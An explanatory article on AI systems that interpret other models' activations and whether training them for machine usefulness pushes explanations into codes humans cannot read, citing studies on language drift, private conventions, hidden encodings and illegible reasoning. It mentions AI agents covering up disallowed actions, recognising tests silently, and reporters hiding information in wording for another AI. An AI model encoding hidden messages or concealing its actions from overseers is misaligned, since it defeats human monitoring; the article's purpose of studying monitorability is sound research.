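# Would AI Systems That Interpret Other AI Systems Drift Toward Representations Humans Cannot Read?

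## AI systems that interpret other AI systems

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. People once did nearly all of this work by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used other AI models to label the parts of a network, run experiments on it, or describe its internal state in ordinary English. An AI system that explains another model in these ways is an interpreter, and the model it explains is the target model.

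The arrangement saves a lot of labour, but it means that people rely on one system they do not understand to learn about another. Developers can train an interpreter by rewarding explanations that help a person or explanations that help another machine. If they reward only usefulness to a machine, nothing in the reward keeps the explanations readable to humans, and with enough training the explanations might drift toward forms that only other models can use.

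### Activations, and why people want them explained

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the lists using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 numbers, so a passage of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million numbers.

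Activations often hold information that appears in the model's output only later, or never. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found signs that by the end of that line the model's activations already encoded a plan to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. When they altered the activation at that point to favour "mouse", the rhyme changed about half the time.

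Getting such things out of the raw numbers is hard. A few individual neurons (single positions in a layer's list of numbers) have an obvious function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected older networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. But most concepts are spread across many numbers, and most of those numbers also help represent many other concepts. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool since then, break an activation into a sum of learned "features" that are easier to interpret individually. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, and there may be millions.

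Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. In 2026 the gap became a practical problem for the people who supervise AI agents. Supervisors typically have one frontier model monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute. The monitoring model reviews the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text the agent writes as it works, so it catches only what the agent does or writes down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

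Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If the reasoning is no longer in the text, the activations are the obvious place to look for it. Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

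### Kinds of interpreter

The simplest interpreters write labels for a model's components. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed how this could work at scale, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 text excerpts with a record of how strongly a neuron had responded to each token, and it produced a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. To score the phrase, they had a model predict the neuron's responses from the phrase alone and compared the predictions with the real responses. Researchers now label the features of sparse autoencoders in much the same way. Each label describes a component's behavior across many texts, so a person who wants to know what the model is doing at one moment has to combine the labels of the active components. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the set of features can also have unpredictable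 gaps.

An interpreter can also choose its own evidence, as does the "automated interpretability agent" that MIT researchers presented in December 2023, described in *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024). The agent is given access to a component of a network, from a single neuron to a whole model. It picks inputs, observes the responses, forms a hypothesis and designs further tests. It then describes the component's behaviour in words or writes code that reproduces it. In one example, the researchers built an artificial neuron that responds to ground transportation. An agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice that "car" scores highest, and then test planes and boats before concluding that the neuron is selective for road transport. The researchers knew the right answer because they had built the neuron, but they used another language model to compare that answer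 with the agent's description.

These agents, built on 2023 models, did better than earlier automated methods but still failed to describe almost half of the test functions accurately. By 2026, agents were using other interpreters as tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an auditing agent had to find a hidden motivation that developers had deliberately trained into a model. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it had a tool that turns activations into text, and in under 3 percent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

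That tool belongs to a newer family of interpreters, which take in the activations themselves and produce text. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the idea in 2024 under the name LatentQA. A language model receives activations from a target model and a question about them, then answers in English. The interpreter is trained on cases where the answer is already known. For example, researchers might instruct the target model to talk like a pirate, collect its activations during a conversation, and train the interpreter to answer questions about the model's tone.

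Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider mix of training tasks and called the resulting models activation oracles. The prompt to an oracle contains the number of the layer, a placeholder symbol for each activation, and a question such as whether a movie review is positive. Early in the oracle's own processing of that prompt, the method adds each activation **v** from the target model to the oracle's activation **h** at the matching placeholder:

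**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The formula rescales the incoming activation to the length of the activation it is added to, so one oracle can accept activations from different layers without separate tuning. The oracle then writes its answer as any language model would.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, then tested them on models that withhold information. Twenty of these were versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B trained to play a game like Taboo, in which the model hints at a word such as "tree" but must never say it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, even though its training had included no activations from models altered in this way. The study also tested two other kinds of withheld information, and on one of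 the three tasks a method that doesn't use activations did better than the oracle.

Oracles can learn only from activations whose contents researchers know, and these cover a small part of what a model computes. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this restriction by pairing a verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer according to how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the score for its explanations doesn't depend on a human reader or a known answer.

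### Three things "opaque" can mean

People who call an AI-written explanation opaque may mean any of three problems, and fixing one often does not help with the others.

An explanation may be unreadable. If one model sends another a list of 8,192 numbers, or a string of word fragments that only the second model can decode, a person who intercepts the message learns nothing from it. Such a message is a machine-only representation. It differs from noise because the second model can use it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an untrained copy of the target model as a verbalizer, they got nonsense that was no use to anyone. A human reader at least notices immediately when an explanation is unreadable.

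Drift is harder to notice when an explanation still reads as English but its words have lost their ordinary meaning. In an example from the online post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the target model is processing a baking recipe and the interpreter writes that the text is about dogs. This could be a confabulation, meaning a fluent claim that is false or unsupported. Anthropic gives a real case, in which an explanation from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. But if a second model, trained together with the interpreter, could reliably recover the recipe from the word "dogs", the two models would share a private code that gave the second model accurate information while misleading a human reader. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even this implausible claim false,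 because it cannot rule out that the claim describes something in the model's actual computation. A person cannot tell these possibilities apart by reading the explanation more carefully.

In other cases the explanation is readable and its words mean what they normally mean, but the interpreter that wrote it is a black box. Suppose a researcher asks an activation oracle for the secret word and it answers "tree." The researcher understands the answer but can't tell whether the oracle got it from the activation or guessed the sort of word that people choose for guessing games. There are reasons to take the possibility of a guess seriously. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites the oracles' own developers as saying that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, and cites other work in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

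The wording of the question may matter too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to test whether a target model "believed" it was in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers asked the question with the two words in both orders and averaged the results to guard against recency bias, a tendency to favour whichever option comes last. A person who saw only a one-word answer could not tell that this correction was needed.

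Some tools for reading activations avoid this difficulty because they contain no second language model. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined in *Circuits Updates*, applies a single linear map at each layer and outputs tokens for the concepts the model represents there. A few tokens convey less than a paragraph of English, but they come from a fixed calculation, so no interpreting model can add invented details.

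### Where practice stands

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to give a complete account of how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 announced that the team had moved a good part of its effort away from this goal. A complete account has proved difficult to obtain, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, when its team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly.

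Text-producing interpreters suit this programme because an investigator can read their output without special training and act on it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA explanations kept mentioning that language well before the model switched to it, as though the model already represented the user as a non-native English speaker. The explanations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

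That kind of confirmation is not always available. Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognised safety tests as tests without saying so. The explanations showed such signs 16 percent of the time in an evaluation of destructive behaviour during coding, and for 26 percent of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was below 1 percent for ordinary conversations, which users had agreed to share for training. The difference is in the expected direction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test scenarios more realistic lowered the measured awareness. But researchers have no record of what a model believed to check any single explanation against.

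Anthropic has nevertheless used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Running them more widely takes a lot of compute, because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, and in May 2026 the company called them impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model in training. Lindsey argues that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. His team does not yet consider such methods reliable enough to be the main safeguard, though these methods can catch problems that a monitor reading only outputs and written reasoning would miss.

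## Why training with a machine reader can pull explanations away from human language

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis described a game for two players. The speaker sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The listener sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both players win if the action fits the state. If the states are fire and flood and the signals are a red flag and a blue flag, the players can win every time by using red for fire and blue for flood, or the reverse. With ten states and ten signals, there are 3,628,800 such conventions, all with the same payoff. Lewis argued that a signal gets its meaning only from the convention the players settle on.

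Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that training an NLA has the same structure as this game. The activation is the state, the verbalizer is the speaker, and the reconstructor is the listener, whose action is to rebuild the activation. A person who reads the text later is new to the game and knows only one convention, ordinary English. The reconstruction score does not measure whether the verbalizer and reconstructor still follow that convention.

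The explanations begin in English because the model that writes them and the model that reads them both start as copies of a language model, and a warm start trains both on readable example explanations. Whether the explanations stay in English after that depends on whether the reward favors it.

### The relabelling argument

Call the verbalizer *V*, the reconstructor *R* and an activation **h**. Training tries to make the average of this quantity small:

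1 − cos(*R*(*V*(**h**)), **h**)

The cosine is 1 when the rebuilt activation points in the same direction as the original and 0 when the two are at right angles. The text *V*(**h**) is only an intermediate step.

Now take any rule σ that replaces each possible text with another, so that no two texts get the same replacement. Change both halves of the NLA to match. The verbalizer writes σ(*z*) wherever it used to write *z*, and the reconstructor first undoes σ, then proceeds as before. The two changes cancel:

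(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*

Denamganaï proves two propositions about relabelling. The first is that relabelling leaves every rebuilt activation unchanged, so any score that compares only original and rebuilt activations, including the fraction of variance explained (FVE), also stays the same.

A toy example has two activations, each made up of two numbers. One activation comes from a recipe and the other from a text about dogs, and σ swaps the words "recipe" and "dogs".

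| Activation | Original text | Relabelled text | Rebuilt activation, either way | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h**₁ = (1, 0), recipe | "recipe" | "dogs" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
| **h**₂ = (0, 1), dogs | "dogs" | "recipe" | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.80 |

The average cosine is 0.88 for both pairs, but a person who reads the original explanations is right about both texts, while a person who reads the relabelled ones is wrong about both.

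The second proposition concerns the reader. Suppose a reader *M* gets an explanation and has to rank a true account of the activation above several false ones, and let *J* be the reader's success rate. Then

*J*<sub>M</sub>(σ ∘ *V*) = *J*<sub>M∘σ</sub>(*V*)

Reading relabelled explanations at face value succeeds as often as reading the original explanations with their meanings scrambled by σ. Success depends on how well the pair's convention agrees with the reader's interpretation. If σ swaps each true claim with a false rival, the reader will prefer the rival. If σ is random, the explanation helps no more than a text on an unrelated subject. Denamganaï concludes that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will recover anything true.

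The argument does not show that trained pairs drift. The English pair and the relabelled pair earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. Switching from English to the relabelled words also meets some resistance. If only the verbalizer in the toy case swaps its words, the cosines fall to 0.60 and 0.28, an average of 0.44, so the reconstructor has to change too. In a real NLA, a wholesale swap would also incur a large KL penalty. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and readability may still be correlated among the NLAs that training produces. Of the two NLAs tested, one showed signs of private conventions.

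Training can pull a pair of models away from English only if some departure from English scores better than English does. That is plausible, since people did not develop English to pack thousands of numbers into a few paragraphs, but it needs to be tested.

### Rewarding help to another machine

The worry predates NLAs. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, is about how developers could train an AI to tell people what it knows when people cannot check the answers. In its set-up, a predictor models the world and a reporter answers questions about it using the predictor's internal state. The reporter should translate that state directly into human terms, but it could instead learn to give the answer a person would believe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers wherever people can check, so developers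 can't use ordinary feedback to distinguish them.

One strategy from this work was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. The hope is that a true report of the predictor's knowledge will help a capable second AI much more than an answer that only repeats what a person would believe.

The counterexample is a hidden encoding. A question usually has many acceptable answers in English, which differ in word order, synonyms and incidental detail. The reporter could give the answer that a person would believe and use its choice of wording and detail to encode the facts that the second AI needs. The second AI would then do its task well and the reporter would earn its reward, but a human reader would see only the false answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar trick in reply to a different proposal. In that case, the reporter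 picks randomly from the answers a person would find plausible, using the predictor's internal state as the random seed, so its answers depend on what the predictor knows without telling a person any of it.

One suggested repair was to train several reporters and keep only the information their answers share, on the guess that each would encode its extra information differently. At the time, it was unknown whether separately trained systems diverge like this. More recent experiments on reasoning text, described below, are relevant to this question.

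Selecting explanations for usefulness can also favour opaque content, even when the explanations aren't written in a private code. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine people searching for the instructions that would best help a human bake cakes as delicious as a superhuman AI's. The most helpful instruction might be to run a certain physics simulation and trust the result. A person could read and follow that instruction without knowing why the cake turns out well.

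By 2025, researchers were proposing to train AI systems to develop interpretability methods by rewarding methods that were useful to other AI systems. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, an online post, sketches a system in which one AI develops the methods and a separate "execution agent" applies them to tasks the first AI has never seen. One such task is to estimate how well the target model could perform with the best possible prompt. The reward rises as the execution agent's results improve and as more computation is saved, and no person reads anything at any stage.

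The post estimates roughly a 35 percent chance that this process would find reusable structures such as circuits and features, a 5 percent chance that it would translate the network completely into human concepts, and a 25 percent chance that it would produce a collection of task-specific tools with no systematic insight for human-led research. The post suggests that penalising the length of the interpretation might prevent the last of these outcomes. Such a penalty would favour compact descriptions, but these can still be unreadable to humans, as compressed files are.

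Developers might leave comprehensibility out of the reward because it is harder to score than faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's real computation. A computer can test faithfulness millions of times by checking predictions made from the explanation. Comprehensibility depends on the reader and is partly a matter of opinion, so scoring it takes either human readers, who are slow, or an AI judge standing in for them. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* rules out AI judges as training targets because the system being trained would learn the judge's biases. A developer who accepts this argument has no automatic way to reward comprehensibility.

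### Language drift in two-agent training

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups trained pairs of small neural networks to complete tasks by exchanging messages. These experiments show which training arrangements produce drift, and what kinds, but the amounts of drift don't predict how much would occur in today's much larger language models.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two networks that started with no human language. The answering network saw one of 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style. The questioning network had a task, such as naming the object's colour and shape. The two could exchange single symbols over two rounds, and both received the same reward for a right answer.

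When Kottur and colleagues gave each network 64 symbols, the pair solved every training case, but the answering network mostly ignored the questions and sent a code number for the whole object. Symbol 14 followed by 31 stood for a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. On new objects, the pair got both attributes right only 25.6 percent of the time. Cutting the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols raised this to 38.5 percent, but an answer symbol still meant different things in different rounds. A person could write the code down as a small dictionary only after the researchers cut the answers to four symbols and erased the answering network's memory between rounds. Accuracy on new objects then reached 74.4 percent.

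The remedy was a channel so narrow that only a simple, regular code worked. An NLA's verbalizer has no such restriction. It can write hundreds of tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands, which leaves plenty of room for irregular codes.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 English dialogues in which two people negotiated how to divide books, hats and balls, each without knowing what the items were worth to the other. They trained a network to imitate these dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to make it bargain better against a second network. When they updated both networks, the language diverged from human language, though they published no measurement of how far. So they froze the second network as an imitation of a human partner, and gave the first network one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

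Even with both precautions, the learner's perplexity on human messages, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that the rise could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. The skill the learner gained against a machine partner did not carry over to people. It beat the imitation network 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people 4.3 to 5.0, partly because they walked away from its stubborn offers.

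#### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found a way to measure drift directly. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence:

reward = log *p*(correct German | English message)

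English was only an intermediate step, and the reward did not depend on whether a person could read it. The sentences were picture captions with human translations in all three languages, so Lee and colleagues could score both the English and the German with BLEU, where a higher score means more overlap with a human translation.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
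| French–English network frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Added rewards for fluent English and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The second network still produced the German for "older man". In another run, "punk" replaced "child" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human caption had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. This is the word swap from the relabelling argument, except that training produced it unprompted.

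The frozen case gives a reason for drift, which the relabelling argument does not. Letting the first network change its English raised the German score by about 2 points compared with keeping it fixed, so the reward favoured the change. But the runs with extra rewards kept much more of their English and produced better German than the unconstrained runs. Unconstrained training drifted because nothing steered it towards these better solutions, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep explanations readable without losing performance.

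The two extra rewards fixed different problems. The first, a language model's fluency score for each message, restored the grammar but left some messages fluent and wrong. The second, a model's score for how well the message matched the picture, tied words back to what they describe. Lee and colleagues saw no swaps like "punk" in runs that used both rewards.

#### Drift that leaves good English behind

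Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a game closer to Lewis's original. A speaker network saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and a listener network had to pick that scene from the description. The researchers then gave the same descriptions to people.

A speaker trained only on reward succeeded 98 percent of the time with the listener it had trained with, but people who read its messages were right half the time, no better than guessing. A speaker that began as an English captioning model did better with people, but reinforcement learning still made its captions harder for them to understand. People picked the right scene from its captions 78 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 62 percent after unconstrained reinforcement learning, compared with 82 percent for the partner network. One description after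 that training read "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Adding a KL penalty raised people's accuracy to 69 percent.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish several kinds of drift. Structural drift damages grammar, as in the camping example. Semantic drift changes what words refer to, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the listener interprets a message differently than a person would. To isolate pragmatic drift, they built a speaker that could only choose among captions that people had written for the correct picture, so all its messages were fluent and true.

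They then let reinforcement learning change more and more of the two networks:

| Parts that training could change | Partner network correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's image processing | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's image processing | 96% | 88% |

The listener network improved as human readers got worse. In one test, the speaker network chose the sentence "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so people could only guess, but the listener picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the two networks had come to use the sentence for something more specific, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

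This is a mild private code, and it may be the most troubling result of the period for interpreters. "Mike has a hat" would pass both a fluency check and a fact-check against the picture. But the speaker also conveys information by choosing that sentence over other true ones, and only the network trained alongside it could recover that information.

Two remedies helped. In one, Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model and used reinforcement learning only to choose among 20 captions sampled from it. With the best version, people were right 86 percent of the time, more often than with the original captions. The other replaced the learning listener with a fixed one trained on human captions. A fixed listener cannot adapt to a new code, so a speaker gains less by inventing one. This change raised human success with the KL-penalised speaker from 69 to 75 percent.

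#### A tendency that returns

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, first built a toy version of Lewis's game with 3,125 objects and a known correct word for every property. They taught the correct words to a speaker network and a listener network, then trained the two together on the task. The task score ended up higher than the language score, so the listener was identifying some objects correctly from the wrong words.

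A later experiment returned to the French–English–German game and passed the error signal from the German network back into the French–English one. The German score rose by 11.32 BLEU points and the English score fell by 10.2. Limiting the length of the English messages reduced the English loss to 6.0 points.

The proposed remedy is a loop that starts by copying the current network, the "student", to make a "teacher". The teacher trains on the task with its partner for a short period, during which it may drift a little. It then translates a batch of sentences, and the student learns to imitate these translations for a limited number of steps. Regular patterns of language are easier to learn from limited practice than odd private habits, so imitation tends to filter out the drift. The improved student then becomes the starting point for the next teacher. With this loop, German gained 12.6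 points and English kept its original score. The teacher's training on the task must be short, because a teacher that trains for too long has already drifted by the time the student imitates it.

When Lu and colleagues stopped the loop after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the networks' English began to deteriorate sharply each time, while their German kept improving. The earlier filtering had not made their English stable. If interpreters behave the same way, a readable start or first stage of training would not be enough, and the protection would have to continue throughout training.

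An alternative is to mix supervised training on human text into the task training. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a small share of human text produced good German but let the English drift, while a large share kept the English from drifting but left the German 3.6 points behind the loop. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that mixed training could collapse in its late stages and that networks trained with the loop got worse at predicting human-written text. It combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

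### Reasoning text under reinforcement learning

Today's reasoning models offer a test of the same mechanism at a much larger scale. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward if the answer is correct. The reasoning comes between the problem and the rewarded result, as the message does in a signalling game. Drift is easier here than in an NLA because the same model writes and reads the text, so no second network has to learn the new code.

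Jose (2025) found that frontier reasoning models sometimes produce illegible, apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026) report in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that removing those passages made the models perform considerably worse, and they take this as evidence that the passages carry something the model can use. Their reading is reasonable, but deleting text also leaves a model with reasoning unlike anything it would normally write, which alone could lower its scores. Sullivan and Koller also reproduce an example from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which the model's reasoning includes the words "Ear illusions" with no discernible connection to its task.

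The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained with this kind of reward, reported that its output was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. The switching may not count as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

#### What the reward permits

Sullivan and Koller give the mechanism a mathematical form. They define a model's language drift as the average of

D<sub>KL</sub>(*P*<sub>human</sub> ‖ π)

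over prompts. Here *P*<sub>human</sub> is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt, and π is the model's own distribution. The quantity grows when the model gives very little probability to things that people would write.

They prove that outcome-only reward places no limit on this drift. The reward depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it. A model can therefore shift probability from readable to unreadable reasoning without changing its reward, provided the unreadable reasoning leads to the same answers. Like the relabelling argument, this result shows that the reward permits drift but leaves open whether drift happens in training.

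Supervised training limits how far a model can drift. The model learns to predict example texts, and its loss rises steeply if it gives one of them almost no probability. Sullivan and Koller assume that there are finitely many possible texts and that each has a nonzero probability in the example distribution. Under these assumptions, a model whose loss never rises cannot let the probability of any text shrink towards zero, so its drift is limited. The limit can be high if the examples are themselves unlike human writing. An NLA's warm start is supervised training of this kind, but the reinforcement learning that follows is not.

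A third, more dramatic theorem holds that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. It is weaker evidence about readability than it sounds, because the proof relies on the best possible model putting all its probability on the single most likely answer, while people sometimes give other answers. By this definition of drift, a model that explained itself in perfect English and was always right would have drifted infinitely far from human language. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue, though, that if people's reasoning on a hard problem leads to wrong answers, a model that writes the same reasoning and then answers correctly must be using the words differently. However, the model could instead write new reasoning that is correct and perfectly clear, which the theorem does not rule out.

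#### When drift appears

The theorems leave open what training does in practice, so Sullivan and Koller trained small versions of three open models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school-level maths problems. They used both RLVR and supervised training, with five runs of each. If reasoning is clear, an outside reader should be able to predict the answer from part of it. To measure legibility, they therefore cut each piece of reasoning off at ten different points and asked three other small models to guess the answer from what remained, without seeing the question.

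Reasoning from the RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow than reasoning from their supervised versions, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog. There was almost no difference between the Qwen versions.

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen avoided the drift because it could already do most of the problems. Before training, it gave a correct answer about 61 percent of the time, but often kept going and invented new questions. RLVR raised its score to 79 percent, largely by teaching it to stop. Llama started at 8 percent and Gemma at 3 percent, so they had to learn new behaviour, and their language changed along with it. If they are right, drift is most likely on tasks that extend what a model can do. Three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for such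 a general claim, and none of the reasoning became as garbled as in the frontier examples.

The most useful finding for interpreters may be that the runs drifted in different directions. Sullivan and Koller repeated the legibility test with readers from the other four runs of the same model, which had the same starting point and training problems. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR runs were worse at reading one another's reasoning than supervised runs were. A developer therefore can't assume that another run of the same model will understand a drifted one. The result also supports the guess behind the several-reporters repair, that separately trained systems would not all invent the same code. If that guess is right, a text that several independent readers can use is less likely to depend on a private code.

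*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) tests a training method that uses several listener models. An AI judge rated reasoning from training on correctness alone as the least legible, 2.1 points below the baseline. That drop is small, which suggests that a modest amount of such training need not make reasoning unreadable. The multi-listener method kept legibility high, at an average of 94.1. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers does not ensure that the reasoning would lead an outside verifier to the same answer. A joint reward that directly targeted this property improved it without reducing accuracy or requiring expert-written examples.

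These results depend on what "legible" means and who reads the text. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers define the term inconsistently. Jose had an AI judge look for meaningless text, while others asked an AI judge or people whether they could follow the reasoning. A strong judge can easily fill in a missing step, so it may pass reasoning that a weaker model or a person couldn't follow. High scores from such judges are therefore weak evidence that people could follow the text.

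Even reasoning that people can follow may mislead them about which parts matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning contributed to its answer, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text alone. They could be identified reasonably well when the final answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

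## What human-readable explanations cost and what machine-only ones gain

When Lee and colleagues let their French–English network change its English, the network that read its messages gained about 2 BLEU points. A developer who loses that little by requiring readable English has little reason to drop the requirement. Other comparisons give higher estimates of the loss, and some of them measure it poorly.

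### How much an explanation can carry

Suppose an interpreter writes explanations of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000. Each token is a choice among 150,000 possibilities, which is worth log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so the most an explanation can carry is

500 × 17.2 ≈ 8,600 bits

The interpreter would reach that figure only if it used every possible string equally often, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. English is much more predictable. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess English passages letter by letter, and estimated from their success that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. A token of English averages about four characters, so 500 tokens of ordinary prose carry roughly 1,200 to 2,600 bits. Two models that could use any string could fit 2,600 bits into about 150 tokens.

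Unusual strings can therefore encode the same information in less space. If training limits the length of an explanation and rewards only the machine reader's success, the pair can raise its score by replacing predictable words with ones that carry more information. The writing quality of NLAs does decline measurably during training.

How much an activation holds is harder to estimate. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that an activation of *d* numbers is a sum of *d* independent concepts, each of which is present, absent or present in a negative form. The activation can then take 3<sup>*d*</sup> values, and a text that captures it completely needs at least

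*d* · log 3 / log |*V*| tokens

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For the 8,192 numbers in an activation of Llama-3.3-70B, this comes to about 13,000 bits. That would take 755 tokens of arbitrary strings, or at least 2,500 tokens of English.

The estimate is probably much too high for most activations, because it treats every combination of concepts as equally likely. A model computes its activations from the text it reads, so an activation can't contain more information than that text. After 500 tokens of ordinary English, an activation holds at most about 2,600 bits, however many numbers it has. In principle, an interpreter could convey all of this in plain English by reproducing the passage, and a reader with a copy of the target model could then recompute the activation exactly. But that explanation would tell a person nothing about how the model had interpreted the passage.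 The interpreter is pushed away from plain English when it has to write a short text about a long context, and when the reward counts every detail of the activation, whether or not a person would care about it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte (*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, AI Frontiers, 2025). If someone could, the model was probably far more complicated than it needed to be. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and Hendrycks thinks the risks often lie in those cases. He would rather study and control broad patterns of activity across many neurons, without first working out the mechanism behind them.

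This is a strong argument against expecting a compact account of a whole model, but a weaker one against an interpreter that explains one activation at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, and a question such as whether the model thinks it is being tested has a one-sentence answer. The point about rare cases still applies, because an explanation that covers only the most prominent contents of an activation could leave out an unusual detail that an investigator needs.

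### What models gain from exchanging vectors

Models that work together usually send each other text. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) instead gave one model direct access to another's internal vectors. As a language model reads, each layer stores numbers called keys and values for every token in a KV cache, so that the model can refer back to that token later. Fu and colleagues had two models read the same question and trained a small network, the fuser, to merge the first model's cache into the second's, leaving both language models unchanged. The second model answers from the merged cache without the first writing any text.

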